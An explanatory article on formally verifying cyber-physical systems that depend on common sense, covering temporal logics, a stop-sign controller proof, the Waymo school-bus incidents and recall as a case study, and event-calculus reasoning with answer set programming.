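# Formal verification of cyber-physical systems that learn and act on common sense

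## What it means to verify a machine that relies on common sense

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that every behaviour of a modelled system meets a written specification. It comes from computer science, where engineers use it to find faults in chip designs and software. Researchers have since applied it to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical things such as a car, a drone or an infusion pump. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists among the results proofs about adaptive cruise control, a proposed collision-avoidance protocol for aircraft, the European Train Control System and quadcopters.

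Those systems have fairly narrow jobs. A car in city traffic or a robot in somebody's kitchen also depends on common-sense knowledge, the everyday knowledge of things, people and situations that people use without stating it. For example, people know that a full cup spills when it tips, and that a driver who stops and waves is giving way. Machines learn part of this knowledge from data, and nobody has written all of it down. Most of the difficulty of verifying these machines arises because a proof can only start from written premises.

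### System, environment and specification

A verification problem has three inputs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia and Sadigh, 2016) labels them S, a model of the system; E, a model of its environment; and Φ, the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier answers yes or no. Yes means that S satisfies Φ in every run possible in E. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in a violation, which engineers can replay to find the fault.

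Fulton and colleagues illustrate this with a small teaching model, in which a car at position x drives at speed v towards a stop sign at position m. Φ is the requirement that x never exceeds m. E is the physics, in which the car moves according to its speed and acceleration and can brake at rate b. S is a controller that picks a new acceleration at least once every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate, at rate A, only under a condition that the designer has to find.

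The condition follows from school mechanics. A car at speed v needs v²/2b metres to stop, so braking suffices as long as v² ≤ 2b(m − x). Before accelerating, the controller has to look one interval ahead, because it may not get to choose again for ε seconds. In that time the car covers vε + Aε²/2 metres and reaches speed v + Aε, and from there it must still be able to stop before the sign. Together this gives

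$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon v).$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every half second, it may accelerate only if a little over 54 metres remain. Fulton and colleagues state the model in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. A theorem prover can then establish the result for all values of the variables and any number of control decisions, which test driving cannot do.

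On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the same car needs 80 metres to stop and can roll past the sign. The theorem remains true because it covers only cars that satisfy its premise about b, and this car does not. The proof also does not cover a child who steps out ten metres before the sign, since neither E nor Φ includes a child. Φ also holds for a car that never moves.

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that the guarantees of formal verification apply to the model, not the actual system. The two differ partly by design because, as *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* explains, a model with every implementation detail quickly becomes impractical to analyse, so verifiers use simplified ones. In the workshop report *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) therefore ask anyone presenting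 an assurance argument to state what it does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to a change of context.

Verification is worth the effort because simulation and testing easily miss faults that appear only under a particular combination of conditions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe such a fault in an autonomous vehicle with three simple, sensible parts. A planner drew the car's path, a safety system braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the hardware. On a tight turn into traffic, facing a concrete barrier, the car could not steer fast enough to follow its path and drifted towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuck in the intersection, stuttering. An analysis traced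 the behaviour to an unlucky choice of parameters for the geometry of the planned paths.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

"Never pass the sign" is among the simplest specifications. Most useful requirements involve order and timing, and researchers express them in temporal logic, which can state that something holds always, eventually or until something else happens. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains it with the example of a robot that patrols an office and has to bring any dirty cup it finds to the kitchen.

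The most common version is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A run of the robot becomes an infinite sequence of steps, each labelled with the propositions that hold there. The basic operator is until, written U. The formula φ U ψ holds at a step if ψ holds at that step or some later one, and φ holds at every step before that. The other two operators follow from it. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for "true U φ". "Always φ", written G φ, means that "not φ" never comes about. The cup errand might then read:

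$$G(\mathit{found} \Rightarrow F\,\mathit{grasp}) \;\wedge\; G(\mathit{grasp} \Rightarrow (\mathit{hold}\;U\;\mathit{kitchen}))$$

A robot might be required to eventually grasp any dirty cup it finds, and to hold any cup it grasps until the cup is in the kitchen. The second requirement combines a safety property (nothing bad happens), which is that the robot doesn't let go on the way, with a liveness property (something good eventually happens), which is that it gets the cup to the kitchen. Designers need both kinds of property because a parked car or an idle robot satisfies nearly every safety property without doing its job.

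The formula is exact, but it describes the errand poorly. A robot can satisfy it by grasping the cup next year, carrying it upside down over the carpet, or dropping it one step inside the kitchen door. If the robot classifies a cup with coffee in it as dirty, it can also take the cup from someone who is still drinking. Any person sent to clear the cups would know not to do these things, but that knowledge isn't part of the proof until someone adds it as a further formula.

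Some of the missing details are numbers, such as a deadline for "eventually" and a distance for "too close to a person". Signal temporal logic (STL) can express both. It replaces true-or-false propositions with thresholds on measured quantities, written μ(x) ≥ 0, and adds time intervals to its operators. For example, F with the subscript [0, 600] means "at some point within the next 600 seconds". If d is the robot's distance to the nearest person in metres, G(d − 0.5 ≥ 0) requires the robot to stay at least half a metre away at all times.

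An STL formula also yields a number, its robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. For a threshold, the robustness is the value of μ. For "always" it is the minimum over the interval, and for "eventually" it is the maximum. Suppose the distances over a run are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 metres. The robustness of the half-metre rule is then 0.1, the margin at the closest approach. If the closest approach had been 0.4 metres, the robustness would be −0.1. A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a value of zero is inconclusive.

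STL's extra expressiveness makes verification harder. Tumova and colleagues point out that verification problems are generally decidable in LTL, meaning that an algorithm exists that always finishes with the right answer, but generally not in STL. Much practical work with STL therefore involves checking recorded or live signals one run at a time. A monitor receives a finite list of times and readings, and *RTAMT* (2025), which presents software for such monitors, assumes in its continuous-time interpretation that signals stay constant between changes. If a hand darts under the robot's arm and back out between two sensor readings, the robustness value does not reflect it.

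### Knowing things and using them

Common sense has no agreed definition, but the literature distinguishes common-sense knowledge from common-sense reasoning. *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?* (Stankovic, 2026) defines the knowledge as self-evident truths and the reasoning as the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations and events. Doug Lenat, who spent decades building a hand-written knowledge base called Cyc, described the knowledge to Communications of the ACM as tens of millions of rules of thumb that people almost never state. Davis and Marcus (2015) illustrate it with questions whose answers are obvious to people, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

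A machine that has the rules still needs a way to use them. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary knowledge, gained from experience, to achieve ordinary practical goals. They complain that research has focused on collecting facts and has hardly examined how an agent notices that its routine no longer fits and recalls the right fact in time. Their conclusion that no system had serious general common sense predates today's language models, so it shouldn't be relied on too heavily. The distinction between having knowledge and using it has held up, and Stankovic (August 2026) still treats the general problem as open.

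In his example, a system knows about gravity and learns that a person has dropped something, so it concludes that the thing falls quickly to the ground. But the person may be scuba diving, in orbit, or already lying on the floor, or the thing may be a feather on a windy day. The system is right about gravity but lacks the context that determines whether the usual conclusion follows. Logicians handle such cases with default rules, which hold unless an exception is known, so a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

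For verification, it helps to sort common-sense knowledge by subject, because different kinds go into different inputs. Knowledge of physics (cups spill, wet roads are slippery) belongs in E, as equations or bounds, and engineers can test it by measurement. Knowledge of how people behave also belongs in E, as assumptions about what other agents may do. For example, a person with a hand on the inside of a car door may be about to open it. Human behavior is far harder to bound than physics, since people vary and sometimes do unlikely things. Social norms, such as leaving a cup alone while somebody is drinking from it, belong mainly in Φ, because they concern what the machine ought to do. Engineers can't measure whether a norm is right, and people agree much less about norms than about facts of technology. The ability to reason with all this knowledge is part of S, so the verifier has to check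 it too.

### Safe learning and safe acting

Safe learning and safe acting are different properties, and a system can have either without the other. In safe learning, neither the trial actions nor the resulting behaviour breaks the specification. Safe acting means choosing actions in operation that keep to the specification even though the system's knowledge of the situation is incomplete.

The car at the stop sign can illustrate both failures. Suppose it learns to drive by trial and error while a runtime monitor, a program that checks each proposed action against the verified model, lets it accelerate only where the inequality above holds. The learning is safe, since the car never overshoots in training and the driving style it learns also obeys the rule. Then, on another road, a branch hides the stop sign, and the camera reports the next sign, 200 metres further on, as the value of m. The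 controller evaluates the inequality correctly but with the wrong m, and the car drives through the junction.

The reverse case is a car that learned to brake by running past a real stop sign about fifty times. Its engineers then froze what it had learned and added a rule that makes it slow down whenever it can't tell where the sign is. In operation it never crosses the line, so it acts safely. But every one of those training runs broke the specification, and on a public road they would have done damage before the car was safe.

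Topcu and colleagues observe that once a system adapts, a verifier's assumptions about it and its surroundings change at run time, so a proof from the design stage may no longer describe the machine in use. They want engineers to verify provisionally and to keep re-checking the assumptions and revising the design. This is a reasonable direction, but it replaces a single proof with ongoing work, and someone has to decide which assumptions to re-check.

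### Three assumptions in the existing tools

Fulton and colleagues found that the usual ways of verifying cyber-physical systems rest on three assumptions that real autonomous systems violate.

The first is that the relevant state of the world is available as symbols from the start. A typical proof about a ground robot assumes that the robot knows the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least within some margin of error. In the stop-sign proof, m simply has a value. A real car has to work out from pixels and laser returns that there is a sign and where it is. Linking the symbols in a specification to sensor data is called grounding, and the proof begins only after somebody has done it.

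The second assumption concerns decisions. The designer must know what the controlled vehicle and every other agent might do in each state. The model can allow several actions in a state, but it must be complete, because omitting one action by one other driver is enough to invalidate the result. If the model lets other agents do anything, however, nearly every traffic situation contains a possible crash, and the verifier reports faults that engineers could remove only by not letting the car drive. To get a useful proof, someone has to exclude behaviour that is possible but unreasonable, and deciding what is unreasonable takes common sense about people.

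Finally, the tools assume a model of the physics accurate enough to predict how each action affects the quantities that matter for safety. This assumption failed on the wet road. Fulton and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss, because the condition under which the car may accelerate is implicitly a solution of the equations of motion. If those equations misdescribe the car, the safety rule is wrong, and the monitor will still enforce it.

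A human driver handles all three gaps mostly without noticing. She guesses that the red edge behind the branch is a stop sign, expects the cyclist to swerve around the pothole, and brakes early on wet leaves. So existing proofs need outside premises largely where people use common sense.

Fulton and colleagues reject the idea of giving up on proof and letting the car drive until its record is good enough. They argue that the amount of driving required is unrealistic, and that in a purely statistical case even a slight modification would force the engineers to start again. A machine that learns keeps changing, so the second argument does count against using mileage as evidence. But it also limits what a proof can show, because a proof about last month's controller doesn't cover this month's unless it concerns something that learning leaves alone, such as the monitor around the controller.

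### Five challenges, and how the list changed

Seshia and Sadigh approach the same difficulty by asking what it would take to write the three inputs, S, E and Φ, for a system with learned parts, and then to answer the verification question. They list five challenges, which they support with examples rather than measurements of how much each one matters. This research agenda has become a convenient overview of the field.

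Environment modelling comes first, and their example is an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic. In earlier verification successes, such as device drivers, the boundary between the system and its surroundings was clear. In rush-hour traffic, nobody can list the variables a model would need, let alone all the ways they might change.

A module that has to tell humans from other objects is hard to specify, because the classic approach would require a formal definition of what a human looks like to a camera. Seshia and Sadigh suggest specifying the whole car instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, and leaving the module without an exact specification of its own. This helps with perception, but not when the rules for the whole car conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found such a conflict in Singapore's official driving handbooks, one of which advises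 a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle while another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. When a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line in a narrow lane, no way of passing satisfies both rules. Most drivers would presumably check for oncoming traffic and edge over the line, following a priority between the rules that neither handbook entry contains.

S used to be a program or a circuit that did not change after it was designed. Now it can include a deep neural network trained on millions of examples, which is difficult to model even when its weights are fixed. If the network keeps learning, the verifier must also account for how it may change.

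The algorithms that search for proofs and counterexamples are limited in principle as well as in speed. Even for a linear hybrid system, a comparatively simple mix of discrete switching and continuous motion, no general algorithm can decide whether the system will ever reach a given state. Engineers have to find realistic special cases that are easier, or accept methods that sometimes fail to give an answer.

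Correct-by-construction design would build the system to meet Φ from the outset. Seshia and Sadigh think this may be impossible for autonomous driving, and propose combining design-time proofs with checks and recovery at run time. In an older scheme called Simplex, a complex, fallible module controls the system, and a simple, verified backup can take over.

The list of challenges has changed since the June 2016 version, which treated generating training and test data as a separate challenge and did not include correct-by-construction design. A later version moved data generation under engines and made design the fifth challenge. The 2022 revision, which added S. Shankar Sastry as a third author, kept those five headings and replaced the single principle under each with three. The environment challenge changed most. The revision recommends using probabilities where data can support them and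 possibilities without assigned probabilities elsewhere. It also treats variables nobody has thought of as a separate problem, and calls for models of human behaviour that engineers start from expert knowledge and update during operation. Under specification, it adds that many requirements on learned systems are matters of degree and may have to be traded off against each other, which a yes-or-no formula can't express.

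They also became more careful. In 2016 they expected the minimum-distance property to be straightforward to specify. By 2022 they warned of many nuances in specifying, modelling and verifying a system that has to keep a safe distance, and stated that there will always be environments in which no provable guarantee is available. In both versions, their remedy was for the design method to work out which assumptions about the environment the proof needs, in a form that the car can monitor with its own sensors, so that it can react when one of them fails. In 2016 they wrote that preliminary work had shown this to be "feasible in simple cases", and the 2022 text repeats that phrase.

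## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Google's parent Alphabet owns, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta during the 2025–26 school year. A stopped school bus ought to be one of the simple cases, because it is big and yellow, with flashing red lights and a stop-sign arm that swings out from the side. Blad (2026) notes in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on a two-lane road without a median.

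### From the first reports to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator inside came out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right side of a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and past the stop arm on the far side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet at about 2,000 cars. Because they drove about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

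Austin's school district, Austin ISD, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the first 19 recorded violations occurred between 19 August and 14 November 2025. On 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while buses were running in the morning and afternoon, and Waymo refused. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, wrote to the company on behalf of NHTSA's defects office to ask whether it had a software fix and planned a recall.

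Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before the recall on 10 December. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software has features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The updated software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped while the bus's lights flash or its stop arm is out.

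### Counting the violations

Published counts differ mostly because they stop at different dates. Austin's count had risen from 19 to 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives a total of 24, after further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, although Blad still gave 23 at the end of January. Atlanta's count rose from six in early December to nine in late January. News reports from November 2026 that give 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta repeat figures from the previous autumn.

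Waymo's recall report lists only the 12 citations that the company tied to this one defect, so its explanation does not cover at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations. Atlanta's count also starts in May 2025, months before the software release that Waymo blames. There may well have been more than one cause. If so, fixing one of them would not have ended the violations.

Five of the Austin violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. They are weak evidence about the finished fix, because the rollout still had up to twelve days left. Later violations are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, "After that, they had another two or three violations" (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to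 Illegally Pass School Buses*).

The fix probably helped in Austin. The district recorded 19 violations in the twelve and a half weeks to 14 November and five in the next eight and a half weeks. The weekly rate fell by more than half, though the second period includes the Christmas holidays.

### The later investigations

On 23 January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. The board looks for causes and issues recommendations but cannot order a recall. It later added a 25 March incident to the investigation, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding, as Talk1370 reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin ISD school bus*.

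On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall had fixed the defect. It did so because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A query is not a finding that the fix failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. Without that total, it is hard to tell from "a majority" how the rate of incidents changed, because the period after the fix lasted almost a year and the period between the faulty release and the fix lasted about two months.

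Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In January it had said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and no public document contradicts this. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica that month. The absence of citations is decent evidence of improvement in Austin, where cameras catch offenders automatically. It is weaker evidence in Atlanta, where reports depend on somebody seeing the car, as the safety researcher Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

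The company also maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States, and Austin issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers in the period when Waymo received 24. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope analysis puts Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither claim is well supported without the number of stopped buses Waymo's cars have encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car.

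### The rule as a formula

The traffic rule can be written in one line of temporal logic. Let *bus* mean that a school bus has stopped ahead where the law requires this car to wait, *signals* mean that the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and *stopped* mean that the car is standing still. The symbol ¬ means "not".

$$G\big((\mathit{bus} \wedge \mathit{signals} \wedge \mathit{stopped}) \Rightarrow (\mathit{stopped}\;U\;\neg\mathit{signals})\big)$$

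The formula requires a car that has stopped for a bus with active signals to stay stopped until the signals end. A car that never stops also satisfies the formula, so a second rule must require the car to stop before it reaches the bus. This is the stop-sign problem from the previous section, with a bus in place of the sign.

The "until" matters most in this formula because it requires the car to stay stopped. At an ordinary stop sign, the car only has to stop once, or F *stopped*, and may then go when the way is clear. Austin's transport director complained that Waymo's cars treat the bus like a stop sign, and the car in Atlanta did roughly this. It would have satisfied F *stopped*, but it violated the formula above as soon as it moved off.

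The operator U requires the signals to end at some point, so if a bus breaks down with its lights on, the formula is false even though the car has done nothing wrong. A weaker version of "until" drops this requirement, but under it the car would wait behind the broken-down bus forever. The definition of *bus* must also reflect state law, because states differ on whether cars must stop on four-lane roads or across a median.

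### The event of 12 January 2026

The best-documented incident happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

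Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise the software from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. Another car followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash.

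The signals were on the whole time, so the car violated the formula. A hypothetical controller, not Waymo's, could be proved to obey the formula while getting its value for *signals* from the remote agent. It would stop and wait for the agent's answer. When the answer "No" arrived, *signals* would become false inside the controller, which would satisfy the "until" and allow the car to go. The proof would still be correct, even though the car would have driven past the children just as the real one did.

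What the proof actually covers is a formula about a different proposition. Call it *reported*, meaning that the controller's input describes the signals as active. The theorem says that the car stays stopped until *reported* is false. To turn this into a statement about the real bus, the verifier needs one more premise:

$$G(\mathit{signals} \Rightarrow \mathit{reported})$$

If the input shows active signals whenever the signals really are active, then a car that waits until *reported* is false also waits until the real signals are off. This premise allows false alarms, which only delay the car, but a missed signal voids the guarantee. A designer can therefore let either the sensors or the remote agent keep the car waiting, and require both to agree that the signals are off before it moves. Whether that would have held the car on 12 January depends on what its own sensors reported, which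 the NTSB has not published. Justifying such a premise for a camera is the problem of grounding, which needs its own methods.

### A wrong rule or a wrong input

An encounter like this can go wrong in four ways. The rule may be wrong, so that a car following it still breaks the law. The sensors may misread the bus's lights or stop arm. A person may supply wrong information. Or the software may have the right rule and facts but still drive the car past the bus.

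The public record suggests that a human agent answered the car's question incorrectly on 12 January. The NTSB has published the question, the reply and the order of events, but it has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see. The car may have asked because its software could not identify the signals, or the question may have been routine. On 3 December, nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance around school buses.

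The autumn incidents look different. According to Waymo, the car was already yielding to the bus when it determined that the car itself was in the way, so it had detected the bus and then made a wrong decision. The rule itself could also be called wrong, since the remedy changes which of two aims comes first, much as drivers in Singapore need a priority between the one-metre gap and the solid double line. The recall report doesn't show whether anyone had written down a priority before. The report is also Waymo's own account, given while the company is under investigation, and it covers only the incidents Waymo attributed to this defect.

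There is little evidence of wrong perception. In The Independent's article *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data about "various light patterns and conditions". It might have done so because its cars misread the lights, or only to rule that out. Any of the four faults could explain a video from 19 December, described in the same article, in which a Waymo car slows but doesn't fully stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it.

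Engineers can often tell whether a bad input caused an incident by replaying it in simulation with the correct facts supplied. If the simulated car now waits, the input was at fault. If it still drives on, the fault is in the rule or the decision, and better cameras won't fix it. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked for the kind of material this test needs, including video alongside the software's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and an explanation of each decision. NHTSA has not yet published a cause for the incidents after the fix, which make up most of its count.

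The two repairs also differ for a verifier. If the rule is wrong, it has to be rewritten and everything proved again. The mistake doesn't show up in the old proof, because the car does obey the rule as written. If the rule is right but its input is wrong, the theorem can stay as it is, but the premise about *reported* needs evidence from tests of sensors and people.

### What a driver reads into the scene

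Even if the rule is right and every input is true, the formula contains nothing about children. A driver who sees a school bus at the kerb knows why it has stopped. She expects a child to come out from in front of it, hidden by the bus until then and perhaps looking at a friend or a phone. One Austin father said of children to Fox 7 Austin, "They don't react as we do." The Independent reports that the local station KXAN counted at least 22 incidents on the bus cameras, with children visible in seven of them. A careful driver would have waited in the others too, because the child at risk is often still out of sight.

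She can also use this knowledge in situations the formula doesn't cover. Once the arm folds in and the lights go off, the formula allows the car to proceed, even if a boy who has dropped his glove is still in the road. Before the lights come on, it requires nothing of the car, though when a bus slows towards a group of children with backpacks, the next half-minute is fairly predictable. NHTSA's investigation covers more than the formula does, including passing a bus that shows signs of preparing to load, such as an arm that has only begun to extend, and passing one that is just finishing.

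She also understands what the stop sign on the bus's arm is for. Koopman says a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post, and he expects a system built on end-to-end machine learning to struggle with such rare rules. He adds that nobody outside the company knows whether this caused the incidents.

A driver who hears the answer "No" from a passenger while red lights flash in front of her looks again instead of accelerating, because the answer doesn't fit a bus standing in a traffic lane with its arms out at five to eight on a Monday. The controller in the example cannot recognize the answer as implausible, because its specification doesn't connect the hour, the place and the bus.

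People have this knowledge and still break the rule. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car moved. To put the missing knowledge in the specification, a designer could add a formula that keeps the car waiting while any child is in the road or seems about to enter it. The car can measure whether a child is in the road, but somebody has to define "about to enter it" by writing down how a child behaves before running.

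## Everyday knowledge written as logic for an altitude alerter and a drug pump

A rule about how children behave near a road would be one entry in a very long list, and artificial intelligence researchers have been trying to write such lists in logic for more than half a century. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving in logic that a plan leads to its goal. Such a program needs statements about what actions do, which turned out to be surprisingly hard to write. The logics that came out of this work have since helped engineers check the requirements for an aircraft altitude alerter and a hospital drug pump.

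### Why ordinary logic fits common sense badly

Suppose a robot can move blocks and paint them. One axiom states that moving a block changes its position, and another that painting it changes its colour. If the robot moves a red block to the table, these axioms don't settle whether the block is still red, because neither rules out that moving a block also changes its colour. Somebody has to add that moving a block doesn't change its colour, that painting it doesn't change its position, and so on for every action and every fact it doesn't affect. With 50 actions and 200 facts, that could mean nearly 10,000 extra axioms. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defines the frame problem as the problem of avoiding all these statements about what stays the same.

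The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work. Pressing the button on a drug pump delivers a dose unless the reservoir is empty, the tube is kinked, the battery is flat or the needle has slipped out, among other exceptions. Even with a complete list, a rule that required the program to prove every exception absent would be useless, because the program could hardly ever do so.

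People handle both problems with default rules. They assume that the block is still red and that the button works, and they change their minds if they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic can't do this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds another premise. If the axioms imply that the patient received the dose, adding the fact that the tube was kinked can't remove that conclusion. The new fact can at most contradict it, in which case every statement follows from the premises.

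Logicians therefore developed logics in which adding facts can invalidate earlier conclusions. One approach treats every change as abnormal and considers only the histories with as few changes as the axioms allow. In the 1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this approach goes wrong with an example known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, firing a loaded gun kills Fred, and facts normally persist.

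People expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and Fred to die. That history contains one abnormal change, Fred's death. But the axioms also allow a history in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, which also contains one abnormal change. Minimising abnormality gives no reason to prefer the first history, so the axioms imply only that either Fred died or the gun became unloaded. Each axiom looks sensible on its own, so a verifier who reviews common-sense axioms one by one can approve them all and still miss what they jointly imply.

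### A dropped glass in the event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and change, in 1986. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain a later version of it using the example of a dropped glass. Dropping the glass is an event. Facts that change over time, such as whether the glass is falling and its height above the floor, are called fluents.

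Say that somebody drops the glass from a height of one metre at time 10, measured in seconds. The description needs one statement about what happened and two about effects:

$$\mathit{Happens}(\mathit{drop},10), \qquad \mathit{Initiates}(\mathit{drop},\mathit{falling},t), \qquad \mathit{Terminates}(\mathit{catch},\mathit{falling},t).$$

The rest comes from a handful of general axioms, which are the same for glasses, guns and pumps. The most important one is

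$$\mathit{HoldsAt}(f,t_2) \leftarrow \mathit{Happens}(e,t_1) \wedge \mathit{Initiates}(e,f,t_1) \wedge t_1<t_2 \wedge \neg \mathit{StoppedIn}(t_1,f,t_2).$$

A fluent f holds at time t₂ if an earlier event initiated it and no event has stopped it since. To check whether the glass is falling at 10.2, a program looks for an event that initiated *falling* and a later one that stopped it. It finds the drop and nothing that stopped the fall, so the answer is yes. Adding the fact that somebody caught the glass at 10.1 changes the answer to no. Because every fluent persists until an event stops it, this single axiom replaces the thousands of statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

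The height needs different treatment because it keeps changing with no further event. The drop therefore also releases the height from persistence, and its value then follows a trajectory, which gives one fluent as a function of the time since another began. In the standard textbook version, an object falls at constant speed, because the solvers used in this work accept only linear equations. At 2 metres per second, the height at time t is 1 − 2(t − 10), so the glass is 60 centimetres up at 10.2 and reaches the floor at 10.5. A further rule makes the impact an event that occurs when the height reaches zero, and that event ends the fall. Under real gravity the glass would land slightly earlier, at about 10.45, and at more than twice the speed, which would matter a good deal in predicting whether it breaks.

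The "not stopped" condition works only if there are no events or effects beyond those listed. Logicians call this assumption circumscription. The event calculus applies it to the lists of events and effects, whereas the earlier approach behind the Yale shooting problem applied it to changes in general. Waiting has no listed effect, so nothing unloads the gun, and Fred dies as expected. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) includes the shooting among more than 30 test problems, and all three solvers it compares handle it.

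In a safety argument, the closed list is a strong assumption about the environment. For example, the model doesn't include a cat knocking the glass off the table unless somebody has added it.

### Asking questions of the rules

To compute with such axioms, researchers translate them into answer set programming. Its programs consist of rules of the form "p holds if q holds and r does not", and a solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. Here "not r" normally means only that r has no proof. Arias and colleagues give the example of a bus at a railway crossing. If the rule lets the bus cross whenever there is no proof that a train is coming, the bus may cross just because its sensor has failed. The language therefore also has a stronger negation, which requires proof that no train is coming. A robotaxi designer faces the same choice between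 negations when writing a rule for passing a stopped school bus.

Most solvers, including the widely used clingo, begin by replacing each variable with every value it could take. This step, called grounding, works well for a few hundred values. But an hour measured in milliseconds has 3.6 million values, and rules that combine times with heights or doses multiply the number of cases.

The s(CASP) solver starts from a question and works backwards through the rules. It keeps unknown times and quantities as variables with constraints such as T > 10, so it doesn't need grounding. It treats time as continuous and computes with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. In one example from Arias and colleagues, a tap is opened at time 5 and water flows into a vessel at 4/3 units per unit of time. From the same rules, s(CASP) can calculate that the level at time 15/2 is 10/3, or that the level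 reaches 10/3 at time 15/2. It can also print the full chain of rules behind each answer, which helps anyone who has to justify the result to a regulator.

The same machinery performs abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would explain it. The user gives the solver a theory T, an observation O and a set of permitted assumptions. An explanation is a selection E from that set such that

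$$T \cup E \models O \quad\text{and}\quad T \cup E \text{ is consistent},$$

where the symbol ⊨ means that O follows from T and E together. In the tap example, the vessel holds either 10 or 16 units. Asked how the level could be 12 at time 14, s(CASP) returns one answer, in which the vessel is the larger one, the tap opens at time 5, and nobody closes it before time 14. If the user marks the opening of the tap as something that may or may not happen and asks for the level at time 14, the solver returns two alternatives, one with 12 units of water and one with none.

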